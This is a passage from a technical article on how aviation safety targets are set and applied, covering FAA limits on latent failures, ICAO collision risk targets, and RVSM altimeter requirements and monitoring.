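Four versions of the reverser show what the two numerical limits do. The average probability is the same for all of them:

| Valve failures per hour | Chance that the lock is broken just before a check | Result |
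|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-6 | Fails on residual risk |
| 10^-5 | 10^-4 | Passes |
| 10^-6 | 10^-3 | Passes |
| 10^-7 | 10^-2 | Fails on latency |

In the first version, the lock is rarely broken, but when it is, passengers on a two-hour flight face a 1 in 500 chance of a deployment. In the last version, about one aircraft in fifty has a broken lock by the time the lock is checked, and only the valve prevents a deployment on that side. A manufacturer also cannot reach both limits at once, because 10^-5 × 10^-3 is 10^-8, ten times the allowed average.

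The best way to comply is to avoid the two-failure condition. After the Lauda Air crash, the FAA required a third lock on the thrust reverser system, so that two failures were no longer enough to deploy a reverser in flight.

The rule is looser for hidden failures in general, including those that cause harm only in combination with two or more further failures. Manufacturers must eliminate them where practical and otherwise keep the time they stay hidden short. The FAA had proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to all of them, but the avionics company Garmin objected that a failure would have to meet the limit no matter how many other safeguards remained. The FAA moved the number into its guidance and exempted systems that meet their probability limits even when the hidden failure is assumed to be present.

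Garmin also questioned whether the FAA had justified the cost of limits on individual flights. The FAA replied that the extra cost was minimal because manufacturers already had to meet the European version. That is a fair answer about cost, but it does not show how many accidents the limits will prevent.

### A design that meets the average and still fails

Appendix D of the FAA's circular applies all three numerical tests to an unnamed system with seven minimal cut sets. The average flight in the example lasts 2.5 hours. Failures whose names begin with A are active, meaning they are detected as soon as they occur, and those whose names begin with L are latent.

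| Cut set | Failures and their probabilities | Combined, per flight | Result under the two extra limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001 (2.5 × 10^-7), L001 (4 × 10^-3) | 1.0 × 10^-9 | Fails on latency |
| 2 | A002 (5 × 10^-5), L003 (10^-5) | 5.0 × 10^-10 | Fails on residual risk |
| 3 | A004 (2.5 × 10^-5), L003 (10^-5) | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Fails on residual risk together with set 2 |
| 4 | A004 (2.5 × 10^-5), L005 (10^-5) | 2.5 × 10^-10 | Passes |
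| 5 | A002 (5 × 10^-5), A005 (2.5 × 10^-6) | 1.25 × 10^-10 | Exempt: nothing hidden |
| 6 | A003 (1.6 × 10^-6), L004 (10^-6) | 1.6 × 10^-12 | Passes |
| 7 | A002 (5 × 10^-5), L001 (4 × 10^-3), L002 (5 × 10^-4) | 1.0 × 10^-10 | Exempt: three failures |

The seven sets add up to 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 0.89 × 10^-9 per flight hour, so the system meets the limit for a catastrophic condition. The true average is lower, probably about 0.5 × 10^-9, because the example uses the probability of each hidden failure at the end of its interval, when that probability is highest.

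The system still fails on two counts. Failure L001 occurs 4 × 10^-6 times per hour and can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4 in 1,000, four times the latency limit. Checking for it every 250 hours would reduce that probability to the limit.

The problem with L003 is harder to fix. Once L003 has failed, either A002 (2 × 10^-5 per hour) or A004 (10^-5 per hour) would be enough to cause the catastrophe. Their combined rate is 3 × 10^-5 per hour, three times the limit on residual risk. More frequent maintenance would not help, because this test assumes that L003 has already failed. The manufacturer would have to make the other parts more reliable, add a safeguard, or make sure that L003 could never stay hidden for more than one flight.

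The original contains some errors. It lists the failure rates of L003 in set 2 and L005 in set 4 as 10^6 per hour, but the arithmetic works only with 10^-6. The notes also label some probabilities per flight as probabilities per flight hour. For example, they give the sum of A002 and A004 as 7.5 × 10^-5 per flight hour, but this is the sum for a 2.5-hour flight.

With the units corrected, the design still fails, but it is less clear that set 2 fails on its own. The notes reject set 2 because A002 exceeds 10^-5 per hour. A002's rate is exactly twice that, and elsewhere in the circular the FAA says that a factor of two could still count as "on the order of" 10^-5. Adding A004 puts the total clearly over the limit.

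### Disputes about the formula

Appendix F of the same circular explains how to calculate the average, but MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the FAA got it wrong. The unnamed writer helped to revise the industry's handbook of safety assessment methods. In the 2022 draft, as in the European guidance, engineers added the probabilities for all flights and divided by the number of flights. A commenter asked for worked examples, but according to MathPages, the FAA instead rewrote the step without further public comment. For a part that may have failed before take-off, the published formula divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the number of flights.

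In the reverser example, the lock's average chance of being broken is 5.1 × 10^-5. An engineer who applies the published formula to the fiftieth flight gets 10^-4 ÷ 50 = 2 × 10^-6, which is about 25 times too low. That result is the chance that the lock breaks during any one flight, so it would be correct only if mechanics checked the lock every flight.

MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk* suggests that the FAA wanted to measure how often a hidden failure arises, although the risk depends on how many flights the failure affects. It gives the example of a failure that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one failure away from a catastrophe. If mechanics find it after ten flights each time, 70 flights are exposed. If they check only every 10,000 flights, 70,000 are exposed, so the risk is a thousand times greater even though the failure arises just as often.

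The same confusion can affect a condition that consists entirely of hidden failures. MathPages' *Failure Rates and Normalized Probabilities* considers two parts, one checked every 500 hours and the other every 2,500. With its failure rates, the method in one of the handbook's examples gives about 2.7 × 10^-10 per hour for how often both parts come to be broken at once. The average probability that both are broken, which is what the limits refer to, is 1.28 × 10^-8 per flight hour by MathPages' calculation. (The stated inputs seem to give 1.21 × 10^-8, but either way the gap is more than fortyfold.)

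MathPages concludes that nobody can use the published appendix to show compliance. This is a little too strong, because the text beside the formula gives the correct method, which is to add up the probabilities for each flight and divide by the number of flights. A manufacturer can also propose the older method, since the circular is not binding. But the formula and the text conflict, and engineers should not have to guess which one to follow.

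A second dispute concerns failures that matter only in one phase of flight. Suppose a failure can cause a crash only during landing and has a probability of 4 × 10^-9 per flight, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts five hours. Dividing by five gives 0.8 × 10^-9 per flight hour, which is within the limit. The FAA tells engineers to divide by one hour instead, regardless of the flight's length, which gives 4 × 10^-9 and exceeds the limit.

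MathPages objects that the purpose of dividing by flight length is to compare aircraft by their risk per distance travelled, and that when the risk occurs during the flight does not matter. The FAA's method holds every landing to the same standard, so a long-haul aircraft cannot use hours of safe cruising to offset a riskier landing. Both positions are coherent, but the first measures risk per hour of flying and the second measures it per landing. The FAA's instruction obscures this difference by presenting the per-landing measure as a conversion to the hourly one.

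### Rules that no number can override

The fail-safe principle rules out catastrophic single failures, so the FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any one part or connection will fail during any one flight. If a single short circuit could open the valve and release the lock, the reverser would fail certification even if the short circuit were expected only once in a trillion hours.

The FAA accidentally dropped this ban from its general rule on aircraft systems in 1970, but manufacturers continued to observe it, and the 2024 rule restored it. While the FAA was preparing that rule, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted a related requirement, on how system failures affect the aircraft's structure, to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused, citing its long-standing position that a single failure cannot be accepted as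 extremely improbable.

A narrow exception covers failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude they would not happen. The FAA does not allow manufacturers to use probabilities to show that a failure qualifies.

A related requirement is that manufacturers examine whether failures are really independent before multiplying their probabilities. In the reverser example, each engine's allotment is 5 × 10^-10 and its valve fails at 10^-5 per hour. If even one valve failure in 20,000 also disabled the lock, that alone would use up the whole allotment. It would be very hard to measure such a small proportion by testing valves, so engineers have to look for the connections directly. The FAA describes three kinds of analysis:

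- **Zonal safety analysis** examines each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, and for mistakes in installation and maintenance. Engineers might find that the wires to the valve and the lock run through the same bundle.
- **Particular-risk analysis** starts from an event outside the system, such as a fire, a bird strike, a burst tyre or leaking fluid, and traces everything it could damage at once.
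- **Common-mode analysis** tests the assumption of independence for the failures in a combination. It looks for shared errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance, such as a mechanic who reassembles both locks incorrectly.

These studies can also reveal failures missing from the fault tree. They may lead engineers to reroute a pipe or separate two cables. If the fault tree already assumed that failures were independent, these changes would not affect the calculated probability.

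### Why software has no failure rate

Valves wear and corrode, and a fairly predictable number in a large fleet will fail each year. Software does not wear out, but any error in it is in every copy from the first day and causes problems whenever certain conditions arise. Two computers running the same program could therefore fail at the same moment, so multiplying their failure rates would not give a meaningful probability that both fail.

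The FAA separates failures from errors, such as mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but a complex system has too many possible states to test, and engineers may not even be able to list them all.

For these systems the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process in which engineers find and correct errors as they design and build the system. They check that the requirements are complete and correct, and then that the design meets them. The worse a malfunction's effects would be, the more rigorous this work has to be, so software that could open the reverser's valve in flight would need very thorough checks.

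The functional hazard assessment still applies, because the effects of a malfunction can be easy to list even when the software is complicated. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Such a system can raise a false alarm, give misleading information or fail to predict windshear.

But the FAA does not convert development assurance into a probability. A fault tree total such as 0.89 × 10^-9 covers part failures but not the chance of a design mistake. Engineers can reduce the consequences of a mistake by keeping safeguards separate. In the reverser, a lock that does not depend on the computer controlling the valve would still hold if the software sent the wrong command.

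## How ICAO's collision risk target was derived

Aircraft can collide even when nothing on them has failed, so planners set minimum lateral (sideways), longitudinal (along the same track) and vertical distances between them. Smaller distances let more aircraft fly the quickest and cheapest routes but increase the risk of collision, so planners have to decide how much risk to accept. ICAO's target is 5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour in each of the three dimensions, or 1.5 × 10^-8 for all collisions en route.

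### From accident records to a target

ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) describes the traditional method. Planners take worldwide accident rates from the past, project them forward to a chosen year, and apportion the result until they reach the risk they want to limit. As a formula:

**target = past accident rate × expected improvement × share for collisions × share for one dimension**

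The Concorde derivation had no equivalent of the second factor, because it only required new aircraft to match the existing accident rate.

ICAO's Review of the General Concept of Separation Panel, a group of experts on the spacing of aircraft, studied acceptable levels of risk in 1975. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL's *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998), data for 1965 to 1973 gave 10.5 fatal accidents per 10 million flying hours, close to the one per million in the Concorde derivation. ICAO also published a comparison with deaths in factories, on railways and on roads, and concluded that a suitable target for aircraft accidents from all causes might be between one and six per 10 million flying hours.

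The top of that range equals the death rate that the panel reported for the healthiest age groups in Britain, six per 10 million hours of life. At that rate, one person in 190 would die each year, which is closer to the rate for people of about 50 than for children or teenagers. Someone probably misplaced a decimal point. If so, making an hour in an airliner no more dangerous than an ordinary hour for a healthy young person would require a much stricter target.

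The table below illustrates how much the other factors matter, and is not ICAO's own working. It assigns the rate of 10.5 per 10 million hours to 1969, the middle of the period, and projects it to 2000. It gives one dimension a third of the collision share. The 10% share is a round number, and 2.3% is the proportion of mid-air collisions in the EUROCONTROL data for 1990–2002.

| Yearly fall in the accident rate | All accidents in 2000, per flight hour | One dimension, if collisions get 10% | One dimension, if collisions get 2.3% |
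|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.1 × 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 3.2 × 10^-9 |
| 4.5% | 2.5 × 10^-7 | 8.4 × 10^-9 | 2.0 × 10^-9 |
| 6% | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 5.1 × 10^-9 | 1.2 × 10^-9 |

One cell comes very close to ICAO's 5 × 10^-9, but the highest result is more than ten times the lowest, and none of the inputs is unreasonable. The method narrows the choice to roughly one power of ten, and planners then have to use their judgement.

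The FAA/EUROCONTROL paper notes that, in most analyses, the number of mid-air collisions rises roughly with the square of the number of aircraft in a region. If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, there will be four times as many collisions in twice as many flight hours, so the collision rate per hour will double, while the rate of engine failures will stay the same. A falling trend in all accidents is therefore a doubtful guide to collisions. As traffic grows, planners also have to keep improving the airspace to stay within a fixed collision rate per hour.

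### The dispute over the North Atlantic

Planners first needed a collision risk target for the North Atlantic, where aircraft fly parallel tracks beyond the range of land-based radar. In 1964 the tracks were 120 nautical miles (about 220 km) apart, and a proposal called for reducing this to 90. *An Aircraft Collision Model*, an article about the 1960s controversy over navigation standards on these routes, describes a confrontation between airline owners, who wanted lower costs, and pilots, who wanted more safety.

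ICAO set up the North Atlantic Systems Planning Group in 1965, partly to study the question. According to the FAA's *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981), the group developed a mathematical model for estimating the risk of collision between parallel tracks, and used aircraft accident statistics to derive a target level of safety against which to judge the estimate. The group first suggested a range of about 1.5 × 10^-8 to 4 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour. It later settled on 2 × 10^-8 because it expected better technology to make the tracks safer. This target covered only lateral collisions and is four times the limit that ICAO now sets for one dimension.

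The existing spacing of 120 miles met the target and the proposed 90 miles did not, given how accurately aircraft navigated at the time. The FAA observes that these two results also calibrated the process. The group had tied the model's estimates to a spacing it was prepared to call safe, so from then on the target reflected a judgement about existing practice as well as accident statistics.

This became important in the late 1970s, when some members of the group proposed giving certain navigation errors less weight in the model. The change usually lowered the estimated risk, even though the flying itself had not changed. The FAA objected that the target, the model and the monitoring rules belonged together, and that the group might have to redefine the target if it changed the model. The objection seems right, because a rate of 2 × 10^-8 from one model may not describe the same level of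 safety as the same rate from another.

The FAA also calculated that the target allowed about one collision in 150 years, but it seems to have overlooked its own footnote, which counts one collision as two accidents. A target of 2 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour therefore allows one collision in 100 million flight hours. Another estimate in the paper implies traffic of roughly 400,000 flight hours a year, so the interval should be about 250 years.

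Navigation improved during the 1970s, and in October 1980 planners reduced the spacing to 60 miles.

### How planners chose the vertical target

Aircraft altimeters calculate height from air pressure and become less accurate as the air gets thinner. So from 1960, planners generally required 2,000 feet of vertical space between aircraft above about 29,000 feet, twice the distance required lower down. Jets burn less fuel at these heights, so the fuel shortages of the 1970s made the extra space expensive. In 1980, ICAO's separation panel encouraged countries to study whether 1,000 feet would be enough.

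The studies began in 1982. Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four members of EUROCONTROL took part. According to ICAO, they mainly used the traditional method and projected accident rates to about the year 2000. Planners also tried calculating how many years would pass between collisions at a given rate and adjusting the rate until the interval seemed acceptable.

The FAA/EUROCONTROL paper shows why the second approach is awkward. It applies the same 1.5 × 10^-8 to three regions, with one collision counted as two accidents:

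| Airspace | En-route flight hours in 1995 | Average years between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasman Sea | 30,600 | 4,357 |
| North Atlantic | 835,500 | 160 |
| Europe | 5,778,000 | 23 |

With the traffic expected in 2000, the interval between collisions over Europe would shrink to 19 years. That might well seem unacceptable, especially next to the Tasman Sea's interval of 3,565 years. But if planners allowed every region the same chance of a collision each year, an hour of flight over the Tasman Sea would be 189 times as risky as an hour over Europe. A target set per flight hour gives passengers the same risk for each hour they fly, whatever the region.

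The countries' proposals for the vertical target ranged from 10^-8 to 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour. With the North Atlantic traffic of 1995, those rates correspond to one collision in about 240 years and one in about 2,400 years. The panel agreed on 2.5 × 10^-9, or one in about 960 years. ICAO says only that the panel chose this value "on the basis of these figures", which sounds more like a compromise than a calculation. In December 1988, after receiving the results of the studies, the panel concluded that a vertical separation of 1,000 feet was technically feasible at that level of risk.

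The value covers technical risk, which is the risk that height-keeping equipment lets an aircraft drift from its assigned level. It excludes controllers' and pilots' mistakes, turbulence, emergency descents and manoeuvres in response to collision warnings. The panel knew about these dangers, and ICAO says they influenced the choice of target. But at first ICAO gave them no numerical value and only advised regional authorities to ensure that the risk from errors and emergencies did not increase.

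The North Atlantic group wanted something more formal. Its region was the first to adopt the smaller vertical spacing, on 27 March 1997, and the group had concluded from its records of operational errors that these errors deserved at least as much attention as faulty equipment. It kept 2.5 × 10^-9 as the target for technical risk and added an overall target of 5 × 10^-9 for the loss of vertical separation from any cause.

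The group set a separate limit for technical risk but let operational risk use whatever remains of the total, so the split is not strictly half for equipment and half for human error, as people sometimes assume. If equipment accounts for 0.5 × 10^-9, errors and emergencies can account for 4.5 × 10^-9. This makes sense if equipment is easier to control than people, but it also means that better altimeters can allow more operational errors within the same total.

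### Why each dimension gets a third

The last division is simple:

1.5 × 10^-8 ÷ 3 = 5 × 10^-9 per flight hour.

Planners can add the three parts because each covers a different kind of failure. Lateral risk comes from aircraft that stray towards a neighbouring track, longitudinal risk from aircraft that catch up with others on the same track, and vertical risk from aircraft that leave their assigned height. The sum is valid as long as planners assign every collision to one of the three.

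As with the 10^-9 limit for aircraft failures, a fixed limit lets planners assess one change at a time, such as a smaller vertical distance between aircraft, without recalculating the lateral and longitudinal risks.

None of this explains why the parts should be equal. There are far too few collisions to establish that a third come from each dimension. The risks also vary with the airspace. On a route with a single track, aircraft have no neighbouring track to stray towards, so most of the lateral allowance goes unused. Planners cannot transfer the remainder to the vertical dimension, so the actual total risk is below 1.5 × 10^-8, perhaps far below it.

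Dividing the target equally can also be expensive. Suppose airlines could cheaply reduce lateral risk to 2 × 10^-9 with better navigation, but would need new altimeters on thousands of aircraft to reduce vertical risk from 8 × 10^-9 to 5 × 10^-9. If longitudinal risk is already at its limit of 5 × 10^-9, setting the lateral, vertical and longitudinal limits at 2, 8 and 5 × 10^-9 would give the same total as three limits of 5 × 10^-9, and the airlines could keep their altimeters. *Aster Consolidated Final Report* (2010), on a European research project, proposes a similar approach. The project developed a method for optimising the targets of all participants in air transport together, taking into account the cost of safety improvements.

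However, an unequal division requires good estimates of both risk and cost, and every region and airline would have a reason to argue for a different division. The best justification for equal thirds is probably that they need no data and leave little to negotiate. This justification was stronger when the estimates were poorer.

### A target based on three collisions

The EUROCONTROL draft guide for navigation projects works through the historical method with published data, so readers can follow a collision target from the accidents to the final number. It lists 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets between 1990 and 2002, of which 65 were of types that air traffic management can significantly influence. In 34 of those 65, the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Another 20 happened on landing, seven involved runway collisions, and one resulted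 from the turbulent wake of another aircraft.

Only three were mid-air collisions: near Tripoli in December 1992, near Delhi in November 1996, and over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002. Each counts once, because the other aircraft was not a large Western-built jet. Over 378.5 million flight hours, three involvements give a rate of

3 ÷ 378,500,000 = 7.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour.

EUROCONTROL suggests a standard statistical method, based on the chi-square distribution, for finding the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with so few events. At 90% confidence, the results are:

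| Number of events | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (en-route collisions) | 0.05 × the observed rate | 4.7 × |
| 3 (all mid-air collisions) | 0.27 × | 2.6 × |
| 129 (all fatal accidents) | 0.86 × | 1.16 × |

The true rate of mid-air collisions could therefore have been anywhere from about 2 × 10^-9 to 2 × 10^-8 per flight hour. This range is about as wide as the disagreement among the national studies of the 1980s. One more collision between two large Western-built jets would have raised the observed rate by two-thirds. The only en-route collision in the data happened at Überlingen on 1 July 2002, so data ending in June 2002 would have included none.

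EUROCONTROL fills the gaps with other evidence. The en-route target takes four steps:

1. An earlier EUROCONTROL risk study put 36% of mid-air collision risk in the en-route phase. That share of three involvements is 1.08.
2. An average flight spends 1.22 hours en route, so 207.4 million flights spent 253 million hours there. The rate is 4.3 × 10^-9 per en-route hour.
3. Flying became safer during the period. A factor of 0.69 adjusts the average to 2004 and gives about 3 × 10^-9.
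4. The reduction for traffic growth, a factor of 0.55 by 2015, gives 1.6 × 10^-9, which EUROCONTROL rounds to 2 × 10^-9.

The third step needs a trend, and three collisions are too few to show one. EUROCONTROL instead used 1,260 reports of aircraft coming too close together in British airspace. The rate of these reports fell by 4.5% a year between 1990 and 2003, and the rate of all fatal accidents to large jets fell by the same percentage. The agreement is encouraging, but EUROCONTROL acknowledges that part of the fall in reports may reflect new collision-warning equipment or a change in how officials classified the incidents that the equipment averted. A change in classification would reduce the number of reports without making a collision less likely.

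The rounding at the end of the fourth step loosens the target by about a quarter, which is minor compared with the uncertainty in the data. EUROCONTROL advises setting a target below the estimated risk when the estimate is uncertain, but warns that using the bottom of the 90% range could make targets impractically strict. Its example does not lower the target to allow for uncertainty.

EUROCONTROL also considered whether Europe was more dangerous than the rest of the world. Using the 26 years between the collisions at Zagreb and Überlingen, it estimated a European rate of 3.2 × 10^-8 per flight, compared with 1.4 × 10^-8 worldwide. But the estimate assumes only 106 million flights worldwide over those 26 years, while the draft gives 207.4 million for the last 13. If the 106 million flights were in Europe alone, which seems more likely, the European rate would be about 0.9 × 10^-8, lower than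 the world's. The estimate did not affect the target, because EUROCONTROL decided that there were too few collisions to justify a correction.

### Brooker's case for consistent targets

EUROCONTROL's result of 2 × 10^-9 covers en-route collisions in all three dimensions. ICAO's limits for the same danger add up to 1.5 × 10^-8, more than seven times as much. At ICAO's rate, 253 million en-route hours would have produced 3.8 accidents on average, compared with the one in the data. (Chance could explain the difference: at that rate, one accident or none would still occur about 11% of the time.)

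Brooker objected to differences like this in 2004. He complained that many targets were old and that they did not rest on a shared view of risk. If one target is much stricter than another for no good reason, an authority may spend heavily on a small danger while leaving a larger one untreated. He thought a consistent set of targets could be built for all of aviation, and air traffic management in particular, but that some values would have to become significantly stricter.

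Others found similar problems. EUROCONTROL wrote its draft because navigation projects were struggling to choose suitable targets, and the draft describes "many gaps and inconsistencies" across types of accident and phases of flight. A working paper for ICAO's Eleventh Air Navigation Conference points out that most of ICAO's air traffic standards have no stated target. The main exceptions are landing requirements and the separation distances that planners derive from collision models. *Equipment failures in ATC* (Subotic, Ochieng and Majumdar, 2005) criticises setting targets separately for each region, operation or phase of flight. It derives a safety budget for air traffic control equipment from a possible 2020 target for aviation as a whole.

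Consistency is harder to define. The EUROCONTROL draft's targets are consistent in the sense that it applies one method to every type of accident. But the method starts from past accidents and tightens every target at the same rate, so the relative risks of different accident types stay the same. Its targets for 2015 allow ten times as many fatal landing accidents per flight as mid-air collisions. Brooker wanted resources to go where they would prevent the most accidents and deaths. To do that, an authority also has to know what each improvement would cost and achieve.

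A stricter target may also change little if nobody can tell whether an airspace meets it. Brooker (2007), in *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?*, acknowledges that collisions are so rare in European air traffic management that their underlying rate is very difficult to estimate. In 2004 he had already doubted that numerical targets suited every part of aviation, and suggested that the approach of Britain's Health and Safety Executive might work better for "loosely coupled" systems, whose parts can vary without immediately disrupting one another.

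The FAA/EUROCONTROL paper describes this kind of approach, which the nuclear industry already used. An authority sets two boundaries instead of one target. Risks above the upper boundary are intolerable, and those below the lower one need only monitoring. In between, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are impracticable or their cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This deals with one of Brooker's complaints, because operators have to adopt affordable improvements even when the risk is well below the upper boundary. The authority must still choose both boundaries.

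The collision targets have not tightened as flying has become safer. In 2012 ICAO restated 2.5 × 10^-9 as its objective for technical risk, although the studies behind it looked ahead only to about 2000. If planners had continued to tighten the overall vertical target of 5 × 10^-9 by 4.5% a year from 2000, it would have reached about 2.9 × 10^-9 by 2012 and 1.5 × 10^-9 by 2026. The 2012 manual does allow authorities to track safety indicators continuously against performance targets agreed with their regulators, instead of calculating collision risk with a model.

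## How the collision target is turned into equipment requirements and checked each year

An airline cannot act directly on a limit of 2.5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour, so planners have to translate it into quantities that engineers can specify and inspectors can measure, such as altimeter error. One example is the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), which halved the vertical separation between aircraft from 2,000 to 1,000 feet at heights between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet. Its targets are 2.5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour for technical risk and 5 × 10^-9 for all causes together.

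### The collision risk model

Two aircraft collide only if they overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. ICAO estimates how often this will happen with a formula called the Reich model. Moek and Smeltink (2007), in *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM*, write out the full equation for a study of African airspace. For aircraft flying in opposite directions at neighbouring levels of the same route, it reduces to

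**collision risk = passing frequency × lateral overlap × vertical overlap × K**

The 2012 manual from ICAO gives the values behind the worldwide standard:

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Passing frequency | How often an aircraft passes another on a neighbouring level | 2.5 per flight hour |
| Lateral overlap | Chance that the two are less than a wingspan apart sideways | 0.058 |
| Vertical overlap | Chance that two aircraft assigned levels 1,000 feet apart are really at the same height | 1.7 × 10^-8 |
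| K | Allowance for aircraft that drift into each other from the side or from above | 1.036 |

Analysts double the number of passings before dividing by the flight hours, because each passing involves two aircraft. The formula therefore counts one collision as two accidents.

K depends on the size and speed of the aircraft. The manual assumes that a typical aircraft is 45 metres long, 45 metres wide and 15 metres high, and flies at 470 knots, so two of them approach each other at 940 knots. They drift relative to each other at 4 knots sideways and 10 knots vertically. This gives

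K = 1 + (45/45 × 4/940) + (45/15 × 10/940) = 1.036.

Nearly all the risk is of a head-on collision, represented by the 1 in this sum. If both aircraft fly the same way, one overtakes the other at only about 20 knots, so they stay alongside each other for much longer and K rises to 2.7. One overtaking therefore counts as about 2.6 head-on passings.

Multiplying the four factors gives

2.5 × 0.058 × 1.7 × 10^-8 × 1.036 ≈ 2.55 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour,

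which matches the target apart from rounding.

The passing frequency of 2.5 was set high to leave room for traffic growth. In the data that ICAO's separation panel studied in the 1980s, European traffic of all kinds was equivalent to 0.575 head-on passings per hour. At that frequency, the same altimeters would produce a risk of about 0.6 × 10^-9.

More accurate navigation can increase the collision risk, which ICAO calls paradoxical. The lateral factor of 0.058 assumes that aircraft stray from the centre of their route with a standard deviation of 0.3 nautical miles, or 550 metres. An aircraft at the wrong height will usually miss an oncoming one because the two are not exactly in line. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1 nautical miles, the chance of lateral overlap triples to about 0.17, and so does the collision risk. To stay within the target, planners would have to keep the passing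 frequency below about 0.84 per hour or require better altimeters. A cheaper remedy is for pilots to deliberately fly a mile or two to the right of the centre line. The African Regional Monitoring Agency (ARMA) encourages states that have not adopted this procedure to do so.

### From the target to the altimeter

To set equipment requirements, planners solved the formula backwards. They fixed the traffic and navigation values and asked how often aircraft could be allowed to lose all 1,000 feet:

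2.5 × 10^-9 ÷ (2.5 × 0.058 × 1.036) ≈ 1.7 × 10^-8.

This is still not something a mechanic can check, because it describes pairs of aircraft. ICAO therefore set four limits on the height errors of the whole fleet, chosen so that a fleet that meets them also meets the limit on vertical overlap:

| Size of height error | Permitted share of flying time | About one hour in every |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 500 |
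| More than 500 feet | 3.5 × 10^-6 | 290,000 |
| More than 650 feet | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 6 million |
| Between 950 and 1,050 feet | 1.7 × 10^-8 | 59 million |

The last limit equals the permitted vertical overlap. An aircraft is about 50 feet high, so one that is 950 to 1,050 feet too high or too low will overlap vertically with an aircraft on the level it has reached. Only half of these errors are toward a given neighbour, but either aircraft in the pair can make the error, so the two effects cancel out.

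Two smaller errors could also add up to 1,000 feet, but this contributes very little to the risk. If errors are independent, the chance that both aircraft are at least 500 feet off in each other's direction is about three in a trillion. The technical risk therefore comes almost entirely from very rare, very large errors in one aircraft. Analysts use the more frequent, smaller errors to help estimate how likely the large ones are.

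The fleet limits then became requirements for individual aircraft. An aircraft's height error has two parts, the altimeter's own error and the gap the pilot or autopilot allows between the displayed height and the assigned level. An aircraft fails the standard if the altimeter error reaches 245 feet, or if either that gap or the total error reaches 300 feet. Each aircraft must carry two altimeter systems, an automatic device for holding its height, an alarm for departures from the assigned height, and a transponder that reports its height to controllers. Pilots compare the two altimeters every hour and must tell air traffic control if they differ by more than 200 feet.

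The same method can test whether separation could shrink again. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues, 2025) examined a separation of 500 feet for aircraft that measure their true height instead of air pressure, and found that the technical risk could in theory meet the target by a small margin. But aircraft would also need different collision-warning systems and protection against jamming of satellite signals, and the technical calculation doesn't account for either need.

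### Measuring an error that nobody on board can see

Pilots and controllers can see when an aircraft's displayed height departs from its assigned level, but not when the altimeter is wrong, because the cockpit display and the transponder both use the faulty reading. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that reports 39,000 feet but is flying at 39,200.

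Regional monitoring agencies look for these errors with ground stations or portable satellite-navigation units that measure the aircraft's true height. The agencies compare this with the true height of the assigned level, which changes with the weather. The standard deviation of the measurement error must not exceed 50 feet. Because measurements are imperfect, the agencies use two thresholds. In ICAO's example, a measured altimeter error of 300 feet counts as a failure, while an aircraft with a measured error of 160 feet is classed as abnormal and an investigation is required.

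A few aircraft with large altimeter errors can account for most of the collision risk, so monitoring agencies try to measure as many aircraft as possible. The North Atlantic programme measured about 80% of the expected fleet while verifying that 1,000 feet of vertical separation was safe. The agency for the Pacific and North America found 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors between 2016 and 2026, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), the record of an Asia-Pacific safety group. A growing proportion were private aircraft rather than airliners.

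To estimate the chance of vertical overlap, analysts fit a probability curve to the measurements and extend it to 1,000 feet. They can fit one curve to all the data, or fit a separate curve for each aircraft type and weight it by how much that type flies. The second method takes more work but is probably more accurate, because a sample may contain too few of the aircraft that fly most.

### Turning mistakes into a rate

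Agencies must also estimate operational risk from reports of large height deviations, in which an aircraft departs from its correct level by at least 300 feet for any reason. A group of specialists reviews each report and decides how long the aircraft was at the wrong level and how many other levels it crossed. Reports often omit the duration, so analysts for the North Atlantic substitute cautious estimates. They exclude deviations in which the crew followed the emergency procedure and turned away from the route before changing height.

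The calculation uses the same model, but the share of flying time at wrong levels takes the place of altimeter errors. One case from 2023 shows how much a single mistake can matter. Controllers in Colombo told their colleagues in Melbourne to expect an aircraft at 31,000 feet when it was really at 33,000. AAMA recorded the error as lasting 13 minutes, in a year with 1,182,067 flight hours:

13 minutes ÷ 1,182,067 hours ≈ 1.8 × 10^-7.

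That is more than ten times the share of time for which the equipment standard allows aircraft to lose their separation. Suppose that two aircraft assigned to the same level really overlap vertically half the time. In airspace as busy as the worldwide standard assumes, this one mistake would have added

1.8 × 10^-7 × 0.5 × 2.5 × 0.058 × 1.036 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-8

to the year's risk, nearly three times the target for all causes. The actual contribution was only about 0.7 × 10^-9, presumably because few aircraft fly that route.

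Even so, it made up almost half of the operational risk in the Australian agency's area for 2023. The agency's estimates for the year were:

- technical risk: 0.101 × 10^-9, against a target of 2.5 × 10^-9
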